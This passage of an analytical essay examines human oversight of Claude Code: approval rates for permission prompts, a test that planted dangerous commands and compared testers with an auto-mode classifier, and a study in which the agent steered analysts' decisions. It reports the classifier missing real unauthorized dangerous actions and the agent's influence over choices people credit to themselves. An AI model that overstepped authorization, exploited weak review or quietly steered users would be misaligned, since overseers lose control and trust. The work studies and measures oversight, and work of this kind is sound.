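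Over eight months in 2026, the share of sessions in which the agent wrote at least 99% of the code users saved to the project rose from under 20% to over 50%. Users kept 65% of the agent's lines in these sessions, compared with 56% in sessions where they wrote some of the code. Baumann and colleagues note that this could mean better code or less scrutiny. Their sessions come from volunteers who adopted such tools early, so other users may behave differently.

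### Whether 93% and 97% are comparable

In March 2026, users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026). By August, Anthropic put the figure at 97%. The rejection rate had fallen by more than half, from 7% to 3%.

As with any override rate, this could mean that people paid less attention or that Claude proposed fewer bad actions. The two figures may also describe different people and different prompts. Anthropic doesn't give the period or the group of users for either figure, and the pool of prompts changed a great deal in between.

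By June, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without asking, and the share was growing by about 5 percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules allowed practically any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and other users had moved to auto mode. The 97% figure excludes actions that no longer produce a prompt.

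Suppose that in March half the prompts went to careful users, who rejected 11%, and half to hurried users, who rejected 3%, so the overall rejection rate was 7%. If the careful users then switch to auto mode, only the hurried users' prompts remain and the rate falls to 3%, even though the hurried users review as they did before.

The opposite is at least as likely, because hurried users have the most reason to switch prompts off. If they do, the careful users who remain should push the rejection rate up. A fall to 3% would then understate the drop in scrutiny, unless Claude's proposals had improved a lot. So we can't read the two figures as a trend. On both occasions, though, people approved nearly every prompt they saw. Most of those prompts were probably for harmless, routine commands.

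### Whether people's attention moved to plans

Claude Code can also present a plan for approval before it changes anything. Anthropic reports that users rejected 39% of these plans, so they clearly don't approve everything by reflex. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) found a similar division of labour in about 400,000 sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. People made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build, but only 20% of the decisions about how to carry them out.

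Anthropic would need an earlier figure, though, to show that users' attention moved to plans. It has published only one rejection rate for plans, and users in 2025 may have rejected them just as often. Users may also reject a plan because they changed their minds, not because they found an error. And a user can check a plan carefully without seeing the action that does the damage. For example, she might approve a plan to "remove outdated files", and the agent might then delete the wrong folder.

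Even when people make the planning decisions, the agent can shape them. In the autonomy study, Claude's most common reason for stopping was to offer the user a choice between approaches it had proposed (35% of stops). In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested what happens at such moments by asking 50 professional analysts to study a dataset with Claude Code and recommend a policy. For each of four decisions about the analysis, a coin flip determined which of two defensible options the agent would favour. The agent then made the best honest case for that option. The analysts didn't know about the coin flip.

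The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% repeated the agent's arguments and only 15% mentioned the agent. More than half rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's.

Both options were reasonable, so following the agent wasn't a mistake, and the analysts may have found its arguments persuasive. But the trial shows why the 70% figure could overstate human control. A model that reads a session's transcript may credit a decision to the user because she stated it, even if the agent's preference determined it. This problem closely resembles Moon and Boudreaux's agenda control, except that here the person sees both options and the agent recommends one.

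### A dangerous command among the routine ones

In addition to collecting these indicators, Anthropic measured the detection probability directly by planting errors. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew that the study was an evaluation, but not what it was about. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command that could not run.

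The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%, including 800 that the testers approved. It allowed only 6 that the testers rejected. The other numbers in the table are calculated from these.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

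If a tester and the classifier had both checked every command, and either could stop it, they would have caught 943 of the dangerous ones. The classifier alone caught nearly as many, so this kind of human review added almost nothing. About one dangerous command in ten would still have got past both.

Testers rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so these rates compare different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the command's timing was random. If it wasn't, the testers who reached 50 prompts may have been quick to approve commands from the start. Fatigue is still a likely explanation for the difference, but even the early rate was very low, which suggests that asking these testers less often would not have made them good reviewers.

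With 1,053 testers, chance could shift the 13.6% by only about 2 points either way. The study's design is a larger source of doubt. Anthropic was testing its own product and had an interest in the result, although a vendor ran the sessions. The testers worked in an artificial environment with no files of their own to lose, and a programmer who sees a command that would delete a month of her work will probably look harder. However, the testers knew they were part of an evaluation, so ordinary users could also do worse.

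The classifier's 89% applies only to the commands in this test. In March, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that the classifier missed 17% of 52 real cases in which Claude had tried a dangerous action the user hadn't authorized. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%, and Anthropic has since changed the classifier. The cases came from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone flagged it later, so, as in an override log, dangerous actions that nobody noticed are missing.

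In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to click "OK", but points out that it would still have let through 11% of the harmful commands. He would also like more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This supports the classifier, but users chose their own mode, and an AI model graded the harm. The comparison also leaves out how often each kind of session was flagged. If the systems flagged 2,000 of every million manual sessions and 6,000 of every million auto mode sessions, for example, auto mode would have more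 harmful sessions per million (144, compared with 126 for manual approval).

### A better safeguard or a loss of authority

The case for the change is strong if the 13.6% figure is roughly right. Of 1,000 commands like those in the test, a typical reviewer would let through 864 and the classifier 110. An approval step that stops so little mostly gives people the illusion of control that Gaube and colleagues warn about. For many users, the realistic alternative was no review at all, since a quarter of sessions already ran without permission checks. On this reading, Anthropic replaced a weak check with a better one and let people concentrate on plans, which they do object to.

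The change also took a decision away from people. In Manual mode, the agent couldn't run a command that needed approval unless a person agreed, so every decisive coalition for that command included a human. In auto mode, the agent and the classifier can form a decisive coalition without one. A more accurate classifier makes this safer but doesn't restore the need for a person's approval. Anthropic sets the default rules for what the classifier blocks, although customers can add their own. Users can still interrupt the agent or return to Manual mode, but they first have to notice a problem, and they now see fewer of the actions that would help them do so.

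Both readings can be correct, because one is about harm and the other is about who decides. They conflict over whether the lost authority was worth keeping, which depends on the reference point. Anthropic's August tests compared auto mode with typical review, and auto mode did better. In March, Anthropic wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully checks every action. In August it still advised people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

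The equivalent of river assessment's best attainable state is a careful reviewer, but the study with 1,053 testers didn't include one. No group received training or saw a few well-chosen prompts instead of dozens, so we don't know whether Anthropic could have repaired human review with reasonable effort. The benefits office's trigger would have required Anthropic to try, because it forbids new delegation until reviewers catch errors again. Anthropic instead delegated more after finding that reviewers missed most dangerous commands, which was sensible if human review was beyond repair but premature otherwise.

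### The missing measurement from 2025

Anthropic has reported no comparable detection rate from the start of the series, so it is unclear whether users' oversight declined. If users in 2025 would have caught half of these commands, oversight fell sharply within about a year, and auto mode replaced an approval process that had recently worked. But there was no decline if they would have caught only 14%, and individual approval was already ineffective. The fall from 17% to 5% doesn't resolve this because it happened within single sessions.

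Anthropic might get a rough answer by searching the sessions it still has from 2025 for dangerous commands that Claude proposed, and counting how many the user rejected. It would need to use the same definition of "dangerous" for both years, and there may be few cases.

To detect later changes, it could repeat the planted-command test every six months with commands of the same type and difficulty. It would need about 1,260 testers each time to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 13.6% to 10%. Some of them should work on copies of their own projects. A similar test with flaws planted in plans would show whether people who reject 39% of plans are rejecting the bad ones.

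Measuring the effect of auto mode on harm calls for a comparison group. Enterprise customers kept the old default for a while after 14 August, so Anthropic could compare the change in serious incidents among them with the change on the other plans, counting all sessions, not only flagged ones. But the two groups differ in many ways, so it would be better to randomly assign some willing users to Manual for a few weeks.

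Customers could do part of this with their own logs, but the logs have gaps. On 15 October, two months after the switch, Anthropic (2026) added log fields that distinguish the classifier's decisions from those of fixed permission rules. On 21 October it added a log event for each action that a safeguard had stopped or questioned, but it removed the event six days later.

Outsiders could also run the analysis. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research* describes a pilot in which three external institutions designed and carried out their own studies of Claude usage data. A similar arrangement for approval records would address some of Willison's concern. It would be more useful soon than in a few years because, as new users start in auto mode, a growing share of Manual users will have chosen it, and they are probably more careful than the typical user of 2025.
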